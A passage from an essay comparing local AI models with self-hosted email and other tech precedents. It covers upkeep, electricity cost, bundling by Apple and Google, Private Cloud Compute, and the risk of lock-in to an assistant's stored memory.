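| A product comes with the device | Windows | Strong |
| A central service improves faster | Email | Strong |

Unlike email, a local model is useful even if nobody else uses it. It also avoids most of the applications barrier. Moving a program from Windows to OS/2 meant rewriting parts of it, whereas a developer can often send the same plain-English prompt to another model and test the results. Popularity still helps indirectly, because volunteers are more likely to convert and support a model that many people use.

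The barrier could return in the software around the model, through features such as those that Google reserves for Gemini on Android.

A local model takes far less upkeep than Fenollosa's mail server did, though probably still more than most people want. A mail server has to run day and night, and attackers anywhere can try to break into it. The owner of a local model can switch it off for a month and lose nothing, but occasionally has to replace the model and its runtime, and depends on others to maintain the software, as llama.cpp's move to Hugging Face showed.

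No one can block a local model from answering its owner, but local agents that book tickets or send messages will have to deal with other people's servers. Websites trying to keep out abusive bots might accept agents from a few well-known companies and reject one running on an unfamiliar home computer. This would repeat what happened to small mail servers, and it would be just as easy to justify.

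**Cost.** Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed reward, so every machine that a large operator adds reduces a small miner's income. Most people who use local AI aren't competing in this way, and the electricity costs them little. The iPhone in the Stanford tests used about 0.1 kilowatt-hour per thousand questions, which costs 1.5 cents at the electricity price used for the miner. Data centers can answer more cheaply, but few people would switch to them to save about a cent per thousand questions.

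A business that runs agents all day is more like a Bitcoin miner. It uses enough computing for lower costs to matter, and if its competitors rent cheaper capacity, it may have to do the same.

Windows, which came with the PC, is the closest precedent for the AI models that Apple and Google install on phones. Few PC buyers compared operating systems, and few phone buyers will compare AI models. Stanley adds that when differences in quality are subtle, people tend to be swayed by brand names and suggestion, which also favors the largest companies.

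**A better central service** may be a greater threat to local AI than it was to self-hosted email. A message from a home server was as good as one from Gmail, provided it arrived, but a laptop's answer to a hard question is often worse than a frontier model's. A local model also becomes outdated much faster than a mail server, which still follows rules from the 1980s. But local AI can improve much faster than email did, because thousands of organizations don't have to agree on a new model.

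Moxie suggests accepting that most people will use central servers, and designing systems so that users don't have to trust whoever runs them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an attempt to do this for AI. If it works as Apple says, people can use larger models with much of the privacy of local AI, so they have one less reason to run a model themselves. But they can't keep using a model on Apple's servers if Apple withdraws it.

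### If models become interchangeable

Local AI could also create a problem by succeeding, as the PC did. When many companies made equivalent PCs, buyers no longer depended on IBM, but power moved to the supplier of the part that was hardest to replace. Haldar expects AI models to become like an airliner's jet engines, which are necessary but only a small part of what the customer pays for. The product around the model would then be the valuable part.

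Whoever controlled an assistant's access to the phone and its memory of the user might gain the power that the model makers lost. Someone who had used one assistant for five years could be free to choose any model and still be unable to switch assistants, because their preferences and past work were stored in a format that only that assistant could read.

Email suggests a way to prevent this. Owning a domain proved more useful to Fenollosa than owning a server, because it made changing providers easy. AI users could similarly keep their instructions, notes and conversation history in ordinary files that any assistant can open. This is easier with language models because they can read plain text, whereas older software often needed data in a special format. People could then use a hosted service when it was better and move to a local model, or a competitor's, without starting again.
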